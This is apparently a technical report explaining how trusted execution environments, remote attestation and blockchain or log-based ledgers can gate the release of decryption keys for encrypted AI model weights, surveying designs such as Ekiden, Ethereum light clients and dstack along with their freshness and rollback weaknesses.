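# Releasing keys to AI workloads only when a ledger permits it, using trusted execution environments

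## How a key can depend on what a ledger says

Ledger-gated key release is a way to control who can run encrypted software, particularly AI models. The owner of a model encrypts it and leaves the decryption key with a program. The program releases the key only if the computer requesting it shows cryptographically what software it is running, and a ledger contains the permission the owner requires. A ledger is an append-only record whose history readers can check, and the permission can be a vote, a payment or a log entry, for example.

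The arrangement combines two technologies that were developed separately, because neither is enough on its own. Bitcoin, the first public blockchain, dates from 2009. In 2015, Intel began selling processors that could shield a program from the computer's own operating system. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that blockchains do not natively enforce confidentiality, so a blockchain can record a decision about a key but is a poor place to keep the key. A shielded program can keep a key, but all its information about outside decisions comes through an untrusted computer.

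Whether the combination works depends on three separate things: whether the program holding the key gets a true reading of the ledger, whether the machine requesting the key is genuine, and what anyone can still control after the key is released.

### Encrypted weights and the hardware that can open them

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but not while the model is running, because computing an answer requires the unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rules out computing on encrypted data as too immature for large models. The decryption key therefore has to reach the computer that runs the model, which often belongs to someone else, such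 as a cloud company or a customer. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page, Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI already use NVIDIA's hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

The model's owner can tolerate this because of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner and operating system. The processor creates a key when the program starts, uses it to encrypt the program's memory, and destroys it when the program stops. A running program protected this way is called an enclave. Intel SGX protects a single process, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including the operating system inside it. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine, but this report uses "enclave" for both protected processes and confidential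 virtual machines.

The machine's owner can still turn it off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists availability and bugs in the application itself among the things its design does not cover. A TEE does not stop a badly written program from sending its own secrets over the network.

### Measurement, attestation and the quote

Isolation is of little use to a remote model owner who cannot check that it is in place or what software is running inside it. Trusted execution environments therefore provide a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration that the enclave loads. In a confidential virtual machine, each layer hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware up through the operating system. Changing one byte in any hashed layer changes the measurement.

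Platforms differ in how much of the software stack they hash. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* that Confidential Containers, a widely discussed open-source system, attests only the virtual machine's operating system and does not verify the identity of the application container running on it.

In remote attestation, an enclave proves its measurement to someone elsewhere by producing a quote. According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running AI safety tests inside enclaves, the quote contains hashes that describe the software, data supplied by the enclave's program, and a signature over both. The signing key is derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. A verifier follows the certificates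 up to the manufacturer's root and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The bytes that the program supplies, 64 of them on Intel TDX, look like a detail, and the security of key release hangs on them. They do two jobs:

- They carry a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. A recording of last month's quote contains the wrong nonce.
- They carry a public key, or a hash of one. The enclave generates a key pair at start-up and keeps the private half in protected memory. Anything that the verifier encrypts to the public half is readable inside that enclave and, so long as the private half stays there, nowhere else.

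Without the public key, a quote would show only that a suitable enclave exists somewhere, and the verifier would have no safe way to send it a secret.

A matching measurement does not show what the measured software does. For that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with that hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) relies on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-identical result, so a single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program. The paper's own pilot, which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private prompts inside an enclave on Google's cloud, fell short of this. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the guest operating system, because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. Google, which owned the model and ran the machines,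 also provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report.

Sealing lets an enclave keep a secret across a restart. In its strictest form, the processor derives an encryption key from the chip's own secret and the enclave's measurement, and the enclave encrypts its data with that key before writing it to disk. Only the same program on the same chip can derive the key again, so an updated program cannot open the old file. The encryption also does not show whether a sealed file is the latest version or an older copy.

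### Bringing the GPU inside

A confidential virtual machine protects the CPU and its memory, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, and the machine's owner can tap the connection between the CPU and the GPUs. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the H100 generation. Much of the design is unpublished, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers and watching the traffic.

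A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU. Each GPU has a unique identity key fused into its silicon at the factory. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key for signing reports from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier collects the certificates that link this signing key, through the identity key, to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid. It then requests the signed report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA signs and publishes for that driver and firmware. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state.

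The keys that encrypt the connection come from a separate exchange. During start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it individual keys for the channels between them. The keys listed by Gu and colleagues add up to 44 on an H100. To transfer the weights, the virtual machine encrypts them with one of these keys and places the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides can access. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall prevents the host from accessing. The weights are in plaintext there because the GPU has to compute on them. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who cut open the chip package to probe it.

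Gu and colleagues found that the payloads of commands were encrypted but some of the bookkeeping data around them was exposed. A hostile host could use this data to follow the commands and perhaps to reorder, repeat or drop some. They reported this to NVIDIA. The problem is less serious than leaked weights, but it shows how much outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about this boundary.

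A GPU's attestation report means little on its own. According to Intel's attestation service documentation, the GPU's trust model relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data flowing between them. A key service should therefore require evidence about both the GPU and the CPU's TEE.

Large models also need several GPUs at once, which the H100 test machine of Gu and colleagues did not support in confidential mode. The later Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that inference throughput fell by about 1 to 3% on a well-configured machine and by 30 to 40% with unadjusted software. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and they assumed the security holds and measured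 only performance. Even so, the loss of speed looks like a weak objection to serving models this way.

### Release without a ledger

The simplest form of key release needs no ledger at all. A key service, often called a key management service (KMS), holds the keys and decides whether to release one. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the exchange has four steps:

1. The key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
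2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the service, through programs on the untrusted host.
3. The enclave sends its quote, with a freshly generated public key inside.
4. The service verifies the quote, encrypts the weights' key to that public key and sends it back.

Owners commonly add a layer of encryption, which doesn't change the logic. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the service, encrypts the first. The enclave sends the encrypted first key along with its quote, and the service decrypts the key.

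NVIDIA's *Attestation* page describes a reference architecture that divides the service's work among several programs. The Key Broker Service takes the request and releases the secret. The Attestation Service checks the hardware evidence. The Reference Value Provider Service stores the known-good measurements used in that check. By default, the system refuses any client that has not presented valid evidence from a TEE. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the enclave collects evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest system and workload, all tied to a fresh nonce. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware, revoked certificates or an unapproved GPU state. If the evidence passes, the key travels into the confidential virtual machine over a secure channel.

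Releasing a key depends on a list of reference values. According to Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, a measurement may have to equal one reference value or belong to a set of them. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the hash of the guest image to be on the list before any production key is released. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system for managing fleets of containers, the model provider defines the release policy, while the software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values on the list. The platform operator is one of the parties that the architecture otherwise treats as untrusted.

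Pattern Labs and Anthropic are blunt about the consequence. Whoever may edit the key service's policy can in practice decrypt the model, however good the enclave is. They consider three homes for the service:

- A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. But an intruder with the model owner's administrator account can grant themselves decryption with a simple policy edit, and the provider has access too.
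- A service on the model owner's own machine removes that exposure. It leaves the owner to build secure key storage and a correct quote checker, both of which are easy to get wrong.
- A service inside an enclave never lets the key leave protected memory. The think tank RAND's guidelines effectively require this for models at its two highest security levels. It is awkward to build where the enclave has no persistent storage, because a restart then wipes the keys.

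Moving the service into an enclave settles who can read the key. It does not settle who can change the list.

### Adding the ledger

A ledger takes the list of approved measurements out of one administrator's configuration and puts it where changes follow a public rule, or at least leave a trace. The release rule then has four conditions:

$$\text{release } k \iff \mathrm{Verify}(Q)\;\wedge\; m_Q \in A(S_h)\;\wedge\; \mathrm{Check}(\pi, S_h)\;\wedge\; H - h \le \Delta$$

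Here $Q$ is the quote and $m_Q$ is the measurement in it. $S_h$ is the ledger state at height $h$, the number of blocks or entries so far, and $A(S_h)$ is the set of measurements approved in that state. $\pi$ is a proof that $S_h$ is the ledger's state at that height. $H$ is the current height, and $\Delta$ is how far behind $H$ the state may be. The service releases the key if and only if the quote verifies, its measurement is in the approved set, the proof of the ledger state verifies, and the state is recent enough.

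The service sends $\mathrm{Enc}(pk_Q, k)$, the key $k$ encrypted to the public key $pk_Q$ that the quote carries. This encryption is as much a part of the rule as the four conditions, because if the service checked all four and then sent $k$ unencrypted, the host could read it.

Both the quote and the ledger state must be fresh, but the nonce only ensures that the quote is. An old ledger state may still list approvals that have since been withdrawn. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could restart a decommissioned enclave with a known flaw to obtain keys through it. An old ledger state that still lists the flawed build would let them do so. Checking $\pi$ and estimating $H$ from inside an enclave is a separate problem, because every message the enclave sends or receives passes through a possibly hostile host.

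Ledgers for this purpose come in three kinds. One is a public blockchain, where many independent nodes agree on each new block. It can also run a smart contract, a program whose rules the nodes enforce, so the nodes can reject an approval that lacks enough signatures.

A transparency log usually has a single operator, who arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with one signed hash at the top. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes. The log shows that an entry exists, but the reader has to decide whether the entries amount to permission. *Aegon* (2026), a design for licensing content to AI systems, uses this kind of log and claims that it is as verifiable as a blockchain and as fast as an ordinary database. The claim about verifiability seems too strong, because the paper acknowledges that a compromise of the operator would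 put the ledger's integrity at risk.

The third kind is a database replicated across enclaves, all running the same measured code. Readers accept a state if it has a signature only those enclaves can make. The database is fast and can keep its contents private, but a flaw in the TEE could undermine both the ledger and the workload.

Either the workload's own enclave or a separate key service can check the ledger. In the first design, the enclave already holds the key, perhaps in sealed form, and its code refuses to use the key until a valid ledger proof arrives. This avoids a separate server, but an earlier step, which needed its own attestation, must have put the key there. In the second design, the key service verifies the quote and the ledger state before it releases any key. When one service manages keys for many models, only one program has to read the ledger correctly, but that program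 becomes the target for attackers.

### A committee of five

Suppose a developer wants no single party, itself included, to be able to decide which software may decrypt its model's weights. It appoints a committee of five, three of whom must record their approval of a server build on a ledger before that build may decrypt the weights. The ledger is a public blockchain, and a smart contract on it counts the approvals. A separate key service runs in its own enclave and accepts ledger states up to 50 blocks old.

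1. The developer generates the key $k$, encrypts the weights with it and puts the ciphertext in ordinary cloud storage. It checks the key service's own quote, gives the service $k$, and destroys every other copy.
2. Engineers publish the source code of the server and compile it. The build has measurement $m$. Committee members recompile the source, or have an auditor do so, and confirm that they get $m$ too.
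3. Members sign approvals of $m$ and post them. The third approval lands in block 1,004, and from that block on $m$ is in the approved set.
4. A data-centre operator starts the build in a confidential virtual machine. The server checks its GPU, generates a key pair, asks the key service for a nonce, and obtains a quote containing $m$ and a hash of the nonce and its public key.
5. The server sends the quote and the public key to the key service at block 1,200, with a proof of the ledger state at block 1,190. The service confirms that the quote is genuine and bears the right nonce, that the proof holds, that $m$ is in the approved set, and that a lag of 10 blocks is within the limit.
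6. The service encrypts $k$ to the server's public key and returns it. The server recovers $k$ in protected memory, downloads the ciphertext, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

If the operator had altered the server to copy out users' prompts, the build's measurement would have changed and the service would have refused the build, even though its quote was genuine. A request at block 1,003, when the chain held only two approvals, would also have failed. The committee doesn't need to vote separately on the GPU check here, because the code that performs it is part of the build the committee approved. In NVIDIA's design, the GPU's evidence goes to the verifier instead.

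Revoking an approval does not take full effect immediately. If the committee finds a flaw and revokes $m$ in block 5,000, a proof from block 4,999 still shows $m$ as approved, and the key service will accept that proof until block 5,049. A smaller $\Delta$ shortens this gap but makes the key service refuse honest servers whenever the network is slow. The server that received $k$ at block 1,200 also still has it. Because the rule governs only the release of keys, the revocation affects that server only when it restarts and has to request $k$ again, unless the designers make permissions expire.

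The conditions depend on different people. For the committee's model, these are the parties who could break each one:

| Condition | Who could break it |
|---|---|
| The quote is genuine | The processor's manufacturer, or anyone who obtains a chip's signing key and can forge quotes |
| The measurement matches the code that the committee read | Whoever controls the build tools, if nobody independent recompiles the source |
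| The measurement is in the approved set | Any three committee members acting together, or whoever can amend the smart contract |
| The proof of the ledger state is true | A large enough coalition of the blockchain's nodes (for a log, its operator; for a replicated database, the TEE's manufacturer) |
| The ledger state is recent | Whoever controls the key service's network connection, usually the owner of its host machine |
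| Only the attested enclave can read the key | The authors of the server software, if it leaks its private key |
| No copy of the key exists outside the system | The developer, who generated it |

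## Early designs: enclaves that act only on proof of publication

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups worked out how to tie a key to a ledger. Their designs rely on proof of publication, which is evidence that a particular message is on a ledger. A small isolated device can check this evidence itself.

### A device that cannot decrypt in secret

*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) is about people who are entitled to decrypt something, such as officials who count encrypted votes or investigators authorized to read private messages. Anyone who holds both a ciphertext and its key can decrypt it without leaving a trace. Ryan therefore puts the key inside a hardware device that never releases it and that decrypts only when it receives proof that the request is in a public log.

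The log is a Merkle tree, and the device stores $H$, the last root (top hash) it accepted. To decrypt something, the operator adds the request to the log and gives the device the request, the new root $H'$ and two proofs. A proof of presence shows that the request is in the log with root $H'$. A proof of extension shows that this log contains everything in the log with root $H$, with additions only at the end. If both proofs hold, the device decrypts and replaces $H$ with $H'$. Checking them takes a few hash computations, so the device can be very simple. Nobody has to trust the log's operator to keep old entries, because an operator who deleted one could no longer produce a proof of extension.

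The operator could still present a split view by keeping two logs. The device would receive the log containing the decryption requests while the public saw one without them, and each would pass every check. Ryan's remedy is to make the device sign statements about its own root. Anyone can give it a value that nobody could have predicted, such as today's date with the closing value of a stock exchange, and the device returns a signature over that value and $H$. The value shows that the signature is recent, and users can check whether $H$ fits the log they have been reading. If the operator refuses them access to the device, Ryan advises them to assume that the agreement has broken down.

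The device checks that a request is on record, not that anyone approved it. Ryan leaves who may ask to other mechanisms. The device also allows misuse to be detected only after the decryption. In *Accountable Decryption made Formal*, a later version that Ryan co-wrote, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system that decrypts in about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log and identifies a misbehaving decryptor within 69 milliseconds. The prospect of being identified may deter an official with a reputation to lose. It is less useful to the owner of a model, because a log entry can't undo the copying of weights.

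### One round of an enclave with no memory

Ryan's device has to store $H$. *Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, 2019) examines what an enclave could do without storing any state itself. The enclave has one fixed secret key $K$, no storage that survives a restart and no source of random numbers. An untrusted host keeps the enclave's saved state and carries all its messages.

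An enclave that encrypts its state and gives it to the host can't be sure of getting the latest version back, because the host can return an old copy. Storing the encrypted state on the ledger has the same weakness, since the host can present an old copy of the ledger with a genuine proof. Kaptchuk and colleagues accept that the host can do this and design their protocol so that the host gains nothing from it.

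The enclave's program runs in rounds. Round $i$ goes as follows:

1. The host computes a commitment to the program, the round number, the program's input and the encrypted state. A commitment is a value that fixes the data without revealing them, like a sealed envelope.
2. The host posts the commitment, together with any public message that the previous round produced. The ledger attaches the hash of the preceding post in the same chain, $h_{i-1}$, and computes the hash of the new post, $h_i$, over its contents and $h_{i-1}$.
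3. The ledger returns an authentication tag for the post, for example a signature. The host gives the enclave the post, the tag, the input, the encrypted state and the random number that opens the commitment.
4. The enclave checks the tag, recomputes $h_i$, and confirms that the commitment opens to exactly the values it has received.
5. The enclave derives the key $k_i$ from $K$ and $h_{i-1}$ and decrypts the state. Inside is a hash of the program, the round number and the public message that the host had to post. If they don't match, the enclave stops.
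6. The enclave derives the next key, $k_{i+1}$, and this round's random numbers, $\rho_i$, from $K$ and $h_i$. It runs the program, encrypts the new state under $k_{i+1}$ and returns the output.

The derivations are

$$(k_i, \rho_{i-1}) = F_K(h_{i-1}), \qquad (k_{i+1}, \rho_i) = F_K(h_i)$$

where $F$ is a pseudorandom function. Its output looks random to anyone without $K$, but the same input always gives the same output.

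If the host reruns round $i$ with the same post, the input, key and random numbers are also the same, so the enclave returns the output that the host already has. To try a different input, such as another guess at a password, the host needs a different commitment and therefore a new post. The new post comes after $h_i$ in the chain, so the enclave derives $k_{i+1}$ for it, and that key cannot decrypt the old state. The host could try a second input on the old state only if the ledger accepted two posts with the same predecessor. Bitcoin's rules prevent this when each post is a transaction that spends an output of the previous one, because nobody can spend the same output twice.

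Kaptchuk and colleagues describe programs that release keys under this scheme. In one, the enclave will not decrypt a file until the host has posted the file's name, encrypted for an auditor. Another releases a key once a blockchain shows a large enough payment to a given address. Their example is ransomware that restores victims' files without the criminals running a server, though a legitimate seller of encrypted software could use the same code.

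How hard the tag is to forge depends on the ledger. If the ledger's operators sign posts, a forger needs their keys. Bitcoin instead uses proof of work, in which miners try hashes until one meets a difficulty target, and the winner adds a block and collects a reward. Anyone can make a valid block by spending enough on computation. Kaptchuk and colleagues put the cost of forging seven blocks in a row at 87.5 bitcoins or more, the income a miner would give up by not mining honestly. The reward per block has since dropped from 12.5 to 3.125 bitcoins, so the same calculation now gives about 22 bitcoins. Because one forged run of blocks could deceive many enclaves at once, Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest limiting how many posts an enclave will accept from a block.

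The security proof shows that a forgery gives the host at most one extra step of computation. The state produced from a forged post is encrypted under a key derived from that post's hash, so the host can't continue from it on the real chain. One extra guess is tolerable for a password counter, but the limit offers no protection when a program's single step is to hand over a decryption key.

The prototype used an SGX enclave and a private Bitcoin test network. Preparing the proof took about 7 milliseconds, and checking it and running a trivial program took under 3 milliseconds. On the real Bitcoin network, a round would take about 70 minutes because the enclave waits for a block and six more after it.

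### Ekiden's timed proof

A replay is harmless in that scheme because the post determines the answer. The committee of five in the earlier example needs more protection because its key service must check whether an approval still stands. The host can withhold recent blocks and show the enclave a genuine but stale ledger state. On a proof-of-work chain, it can also cut the enclave off from the network and mine a private continuation with whatever contents it chooses. A miner with a quarter of the network's computing power (hash power) finds a block every 40 minutes on average, compared with every 10 minutes for the whole network. Each of the miner's blocks is valid, so the enclave can detect the private chain only by how slowly the blocks arrive.

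*Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in a system that runs confidential smart contracts in SGX enclaves and stores their encrypted state on a blockchain. The blockchain solves part of the problem by rejecting any update that started from an old state, which it can detect because each update identifies its starting state. This check doesn't protect outputs, which can't be taken back once someone has read them. Ekiden therefore encrypts each output under a fresh key and sends the ciphertext to the user. The enclave then posts the new state and releases the key only after verifying a proof that the post is on the chain.

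For proof-of-work chains, the proof has a time limit:

1. The enclave stores a recent block as a checkpoint and takes the mining difficulty from it.
2. It reads its clock, which gives $t_1$. Then it generates a random nonce and asks the host to publish the message together with the nonce.
3. The host returns a chain of blocks that runs from the checkpoint, through the block containing the message and nonce, to at least $n_c$ further blocks, called confirmations.
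4. The enclave reads its clock again, which gives $t_2$. It accepts the proof if the blocks link up, none is easier than the checkpoint, and

$$t_2 - t_1 < n_c \cdot \tau \cdot \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the expected time between blocks, and $\epsilon$ is a slack factor that allows for bad luck in mining.

The nonce stops an attacker from mining the confirmations in advance. Delaying the clock's answers doesn't help the attacker, because the enclave reveals the nonce only after it receives $t_1$ and asks for $t_2$ only after it receives the proof. The interval it measures is therefore never shorter than the time the attacker had for mining.

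Cheng and colleagues suggest 80 confirmations and a slack factor of 1.6, which on Bitcoin means a limit of 1,280 minutes. By their estimate, an attacker with 25% of the hash power would then need about $2^{112}$ hashes to forge a proof, at a time when one Bitcoin block took about $2^{73}$. An honest proof would fail with probability $2^{-19}$, about once in 500,000 attempts.

The numbers are easier to follow with a limit of 1,200 minutes, a slack factor of 1.5. At one block every 40 minutes, the attacker expects 30 blocks in that time and needs 80. If the number of blocks follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 30, the chance of reaching 80 is about 3 in $10^{14}$ per attempt, and every attempt ties up a quarter of the network's hash power for 20 hours. A Poisson estimate for both limits gives:

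| Time limit | Blocks the attacker expects | Chance that the attacker reaches 80 | Chance that an honest proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 minutes | 30 | 3 in $10^{14}$ | 1 in 23,000 |
| 1,280 minutes | 32 | 7.5 in $10^{13}$ | 1 in 500,000 |

The safety margin shrinks quickly as the attacker's share of the hash power grows. With half the hash power, the attacker would beat the 1,200-minute limit about once in 130 attempts, and with two-thirds would on average reach 80 blocks right at the limit. Honest users' proofs take more than 13 hours on average, which is a long time for a server to wait for a key. If the attacker's quarter of the hash power had been mining the public chain before the attack, that chain would also slow down until its difficulty adjusted, and about 13% of honest proofs would miss the deadline. Cheng and colleagues built their prototype on Tendermint, a consensus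 system that relies on signatures instead of mining.

Without a trusted clock, the test fails because an attacker can take as long as needed to mine the 80 blocks. The attacker with 25% of the hash power finishes in a little over two days, and a miner with 1% finishes in eight weeks. The only remaining deterrent is the cost, which is 250 bitcoins in lost block rewards at today's rate.

### Whether enclaves have a clock

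Server enclaves based on SGX do not have a trusted clock of their own. Intel once offered a trusted time service to SGX programs, but never on server hardware, and it withdrew the service from Linux with version 2.9 of its development kit. Intel now notes that some cloud providers use a remote time source. Cheng and colleagues point out that the operating system could delay answers from Intel's service, so a reading only showed that the time was no earlier than the time reported. The processor also has a time-stamp counter that ticks at a fixed rate, but *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on trusted time, notes that the operating system can change its value and that a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can shift and rescale it.

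Confidential virtual machines protect the counter better. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) reports that both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP can protect it against a malicious hypervisor. On TDX, a hypervisor that shifts the counter causes an error when the virtual machine next resumes. TDX makes this protection mandatory while SEV-SNP leaves it optional, according to a developer's note that Tosatti (2024) quotes on the Linux kernel mailing list. A key service on AMD hardware therefore has to make sure that the protection is on. Linux developers were still reviewing the host's side of the AMD feature in August 2025 (Dadhania, 2025). The software inside the virtual machine must also use the protected counter. A kernel patch by Christopherson, *x86/paravirt*, stops Linux from replacing it with a clock that the hypervisor emulates.

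A protected counter measures elapsed time, which is all that Ekiden's inequality requires, but it doesn't give the date. The enclave has to get that from a server, and *SoK: State of the Time* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, warns that securing the contents of network packets does not stop the host from delaying them. The enclave can use the counter to limit the harm by sending the time server a nonce and measuring how long the signed reply takes. If the reply takes ten seconds, the time in it is at most ten seconds old, and the enclave can reject replies that take too long. A current confidential virtual machine can therefore have a usable clock if its owner trusts whoever runs the time server.

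### Checking signatures instead of work

Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, replaced mining in 2022 with validators, who deposit currency as a stake and sign votes for blocks. Forging a block now requires validators' keys rather than computing power. An enclave that has the right public keys can check a quorum of signatures in moments instead of waiting 13 hours.

Ethereum has far too many validators for a small program to follow them all. Since its Altair upgrade in 2021, the protocol has picked 512 of them at random to form a sync committee, which signs block headers for about 27 hours before another committee takes over. Helios is a light client built on this mechanism. zkSecurity, a firm that began an audit of one Helios-based program in April 2025, lays out the steps:

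1. The client starts from a block header that it already trusts, and from the sync committee of that period.
2. It works through a series of updates. The current committee's signatures vouch for a newer header, and a Merkle proof against that header identifies the next committee.
3. It verifies a finality update, which points to a header that Ethereum has finalised.
4. It checks Merkle proofs against the state root in the finalised header. These can show, for instance, that a particular contract lists a particular measurement as approved.

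An untrusted RPC provider can supply all these data, because false data fail the checks. Marlin reports in *Run Helios client inside oyster from altair checkpoint* that it ran the Helios client this way inside one of its own enclaves, using commercial RPC providers. The client caught up from a checkpoint at the Altair upgrade in three minutes.

A block is final when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it in two successive stages. To reverse it, validators with at least a third of all the stake would have to cast contradictory votes, and the protocol would confiscate their deposits. Bitcoin blocks never become final in this sense, but the chance of reversal falls as more blocks are added after them. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 29 systems that combine enclaves with blockchains, shows that when a chain temporarily splits, a host can run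 two copies of an enclave and feed each a different branch. A key service that waits for finality avoids acting on a branch that the network later abandons.

The sync committee's guarantee is weaker than finality, which rests on a vote of all validators backed by financial penalties. Under Altair's rules, committee members who sign a false header do not lose their deposits, so a light client relies on the honesty of a random sample of validators.

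A light client must also be configured for the right chain. The program that zkSecurity audited runs Helios's checks inside a system that produces mathematical proofs of correct execution. It took the values that identify the chain from its operator and did not reveal them in the finished proof, so a reader could not tell which chain the proof was about. The auditors also found that the operator might be able to insert an arbitrary next committee. Both faults were in the program around Helios. The light client itself was largely outside the audit's scope, though the auditors called its documentation limited and recommended a fuller review. An enclave can have the same problem if the host supplies the chain's identity as an ordinary setting, because the host can then choose the chain. The chain's identity therefore belongs in the measured code or configuration.

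Security also depends on the starting checkpoint, and an old one is dangerous. Validators can withdraw their stake and leave, but their keys still produce valid signatures for the period in which they served. An attacker who buys or steals 342 of the 512 keys of a past committee, just over two-thirds, can sign in a false successor committee made up of the attacker's own keys and continue the false chain to the present. A client that starts from a checkpoint before that committee's term cannot detect this from signatures alone, while one that starts later rejects the false chain. A client that starts from 2021, as Marlin's did, depends on every committee since then, at roughly 320 a year.

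A recent checkpoint reduces the exposure, but the enclave has to get it from somewhere. Developers can build it into the measured code, but then each new checkpoint changes the measurement and requires a new approval. A party whose signature the enclave can verify could supply it instead, though everyone would then have to trust that party. The enclave can also save the latest checkpoint it has verified, which works only if something prevents rollback to an older file.

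### An agreed state may still be an old one

A light client proves that the validators agreed on a ledger state, but not that it is the latest state they agreed on. In the committee's example, a host that never passes on block 5,000 can hide the revocation from the key service indefinitely, because every signature on the older state is genuine and its header is final. Ethereum's light-client rules compare each header with the client's clock, but only to reject headers from the future.

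In the release rule, signatures supply the proof $\pi$ that a ledger state is real, but the current height $H$ has to come from elsewhere. On Ethereum a trusted clock is enough, because the protocol divides time into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and the enclave can calculate the current slot from the time. The limit $\Delta$ then becomes a maximum age in slots. Finalised headers are normally 64 to 96 slots old, so the limit of 50 blocks in the committee's example would reject them. A limit of 100 slots would work, but a revoked build could remain usable for up to 20 minutes.

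An enclave that can't reliably tell the date can post a nonce, as in Ekiden, and wait for it to appear in a finalised block. That block's state must be more recent than the nonce. This costs a transaction fee and takes about 15 minutes. The enclave still needs a way to measure elapsed time, because otherwise the host could deliver the proof a year late. Wilde and colleagues describe a related method in the IntegriTEE system, whose enclave regularly posts the current block height and answers queries only if it receives an acknowledgment.

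Other systems in the survey leave the check to the user. The enclave includes its latest block height in each answer, and the user compares that with the real chain. This works for someone checking their own account balance, who wants a current answer, but it is poorly suited to key release because the host of the machine requesting the key may benefit from an old approval.

Connecting to more blockchain nodes protects an enclave only if its host cannot impersonate them. Wilde and colleagues note that an enclave outside the consensus process needs at least one honest node, and that Bitcoin's light clients are advised to connect to four or more. A hostile host that carries all the enclave's traffic can impersonate all four, so the enclave has to authenticate each node, for instance with a public key in its measured code, and refuse to release keys when too few reply. The host can still block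 every connection, and honest servers will get no keys while it does.

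## dstack: a smart contract that decides which AI software gets keys

dstack is open-source software that puts an arrangement like the committee's into practice. It runs applications in confidential virtual machines, and its key service gives an application its keys only if smart contracts list the application's software as approved. Phala, the company that develops dstack, also rents out machines that run it through a service called Phala Cloud. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, set out the design. The uses they have in mind include training AI models where the data's providers and the developer have competing interests, and AI agents that operate without human intervention.

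All three work for Phala, and most public claims about how dstack behaves come from the company. The main outside evidence is zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), which examined part of the code. Lit Protocol, a service that handles signing and encryption for other applications, runs on dstack and documents its deployment. Secret Network's *Choosing the KMS Provider* lists dstack's key service as one option for customers' machines.

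Using a smart contract to control key release is optional. According to Phala's *Deploying with Onchain KMS*, Phala Cloud customers who don't pick a blockchain get the company's centralised key service.

### The contracts and the compose hash

Two contracts hold the policy. Many applications share the first, DstackKms, which is called KmsAuth by Zhou and colleagues and in some of Phala's documents. It lists approved images of dstack's operating system and approved builds of the key service. Phala operates one DstackKms on Ethereum and another on Base, a cheaper chain built on top of Ethereum. Each application also has its own contract, DstackApp, which its owner creates through DstackKms. According to Phala, DstackApp stores the owner's address, a list of the software that may run under the application's identity, and a list of the machines that may run it.

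dstack identifies an application's software by its compose hash. Applications run in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the libraries it needs, and a compose file lists the containers to start and their settings. A manifest called app-compose.json contains the whole compose file along with other settings, such as whether the logs are public. The compose hash is the SHA-256 hash of this manifest, after dstack has sorted its fields so that every tool gets the same result. If an engineer changes any field, the hash changes, and the application can't get its keys until the owner adds the new hash to DstackApp.

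Phala claims that nobody can run a new container image under an old approved hash, but zkSecurity found that this holds only if the compose file names the image by its digest. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, while a tag such as "latest" is a label that anyone with access to the image registry can attach to a different image. If someone does this, the compose file and its hash stay the same, and the next time the virtual machine starts, it downloads and runs the new image and still produces a valid quote. Phala agreed to require digests for production use in its documentation and examples. The committee would therefore have to read the manifest and reject any tag before approving a hash.

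The compose hash also leaves out some of the files that the host passes to the virtual machine:

| Input | Does the compose hash cover it? | Who could change it without changing the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Container image named by digest | Yes | Nobody |
| Container image named by tag | Only the tag | Anyone who can write to the image registry |
| Script that runs before the containers start | Yes | Nobody |
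| Names of the environment variables | Yes | Nobody |
| Values of the environment variables | No | The host |
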